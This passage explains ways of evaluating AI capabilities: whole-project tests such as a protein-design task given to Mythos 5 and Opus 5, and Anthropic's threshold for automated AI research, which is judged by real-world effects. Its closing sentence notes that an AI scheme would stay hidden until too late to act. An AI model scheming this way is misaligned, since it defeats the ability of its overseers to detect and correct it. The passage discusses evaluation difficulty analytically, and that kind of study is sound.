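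One way around this is to give a system a complete project and a fixed budget, then judge the result. In a small test of this kind, Anthropic gave models 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target and ignore a close relative. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 failed in both of its runs, although the two models had scored about the same on shorter biology tests. With so few runs, chance could explain some of the difference. Still, short tests can mislead in either direction, since the biology tests overestimated how well Opus 5 would do on a long project and ProgramBench underestimated what a model could do with more sessions.

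Another approach is to measure effects in the world, whatever produced them. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research works partly in this way. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. The second test applies whether one instance or ten thousand did the work. Anthropic has revised this threshold repeatedly and admits that it has been difficult to put into practice. The approach is also hard to apply to scheming, because a successful scheme would stay hidden until it was too late to act.
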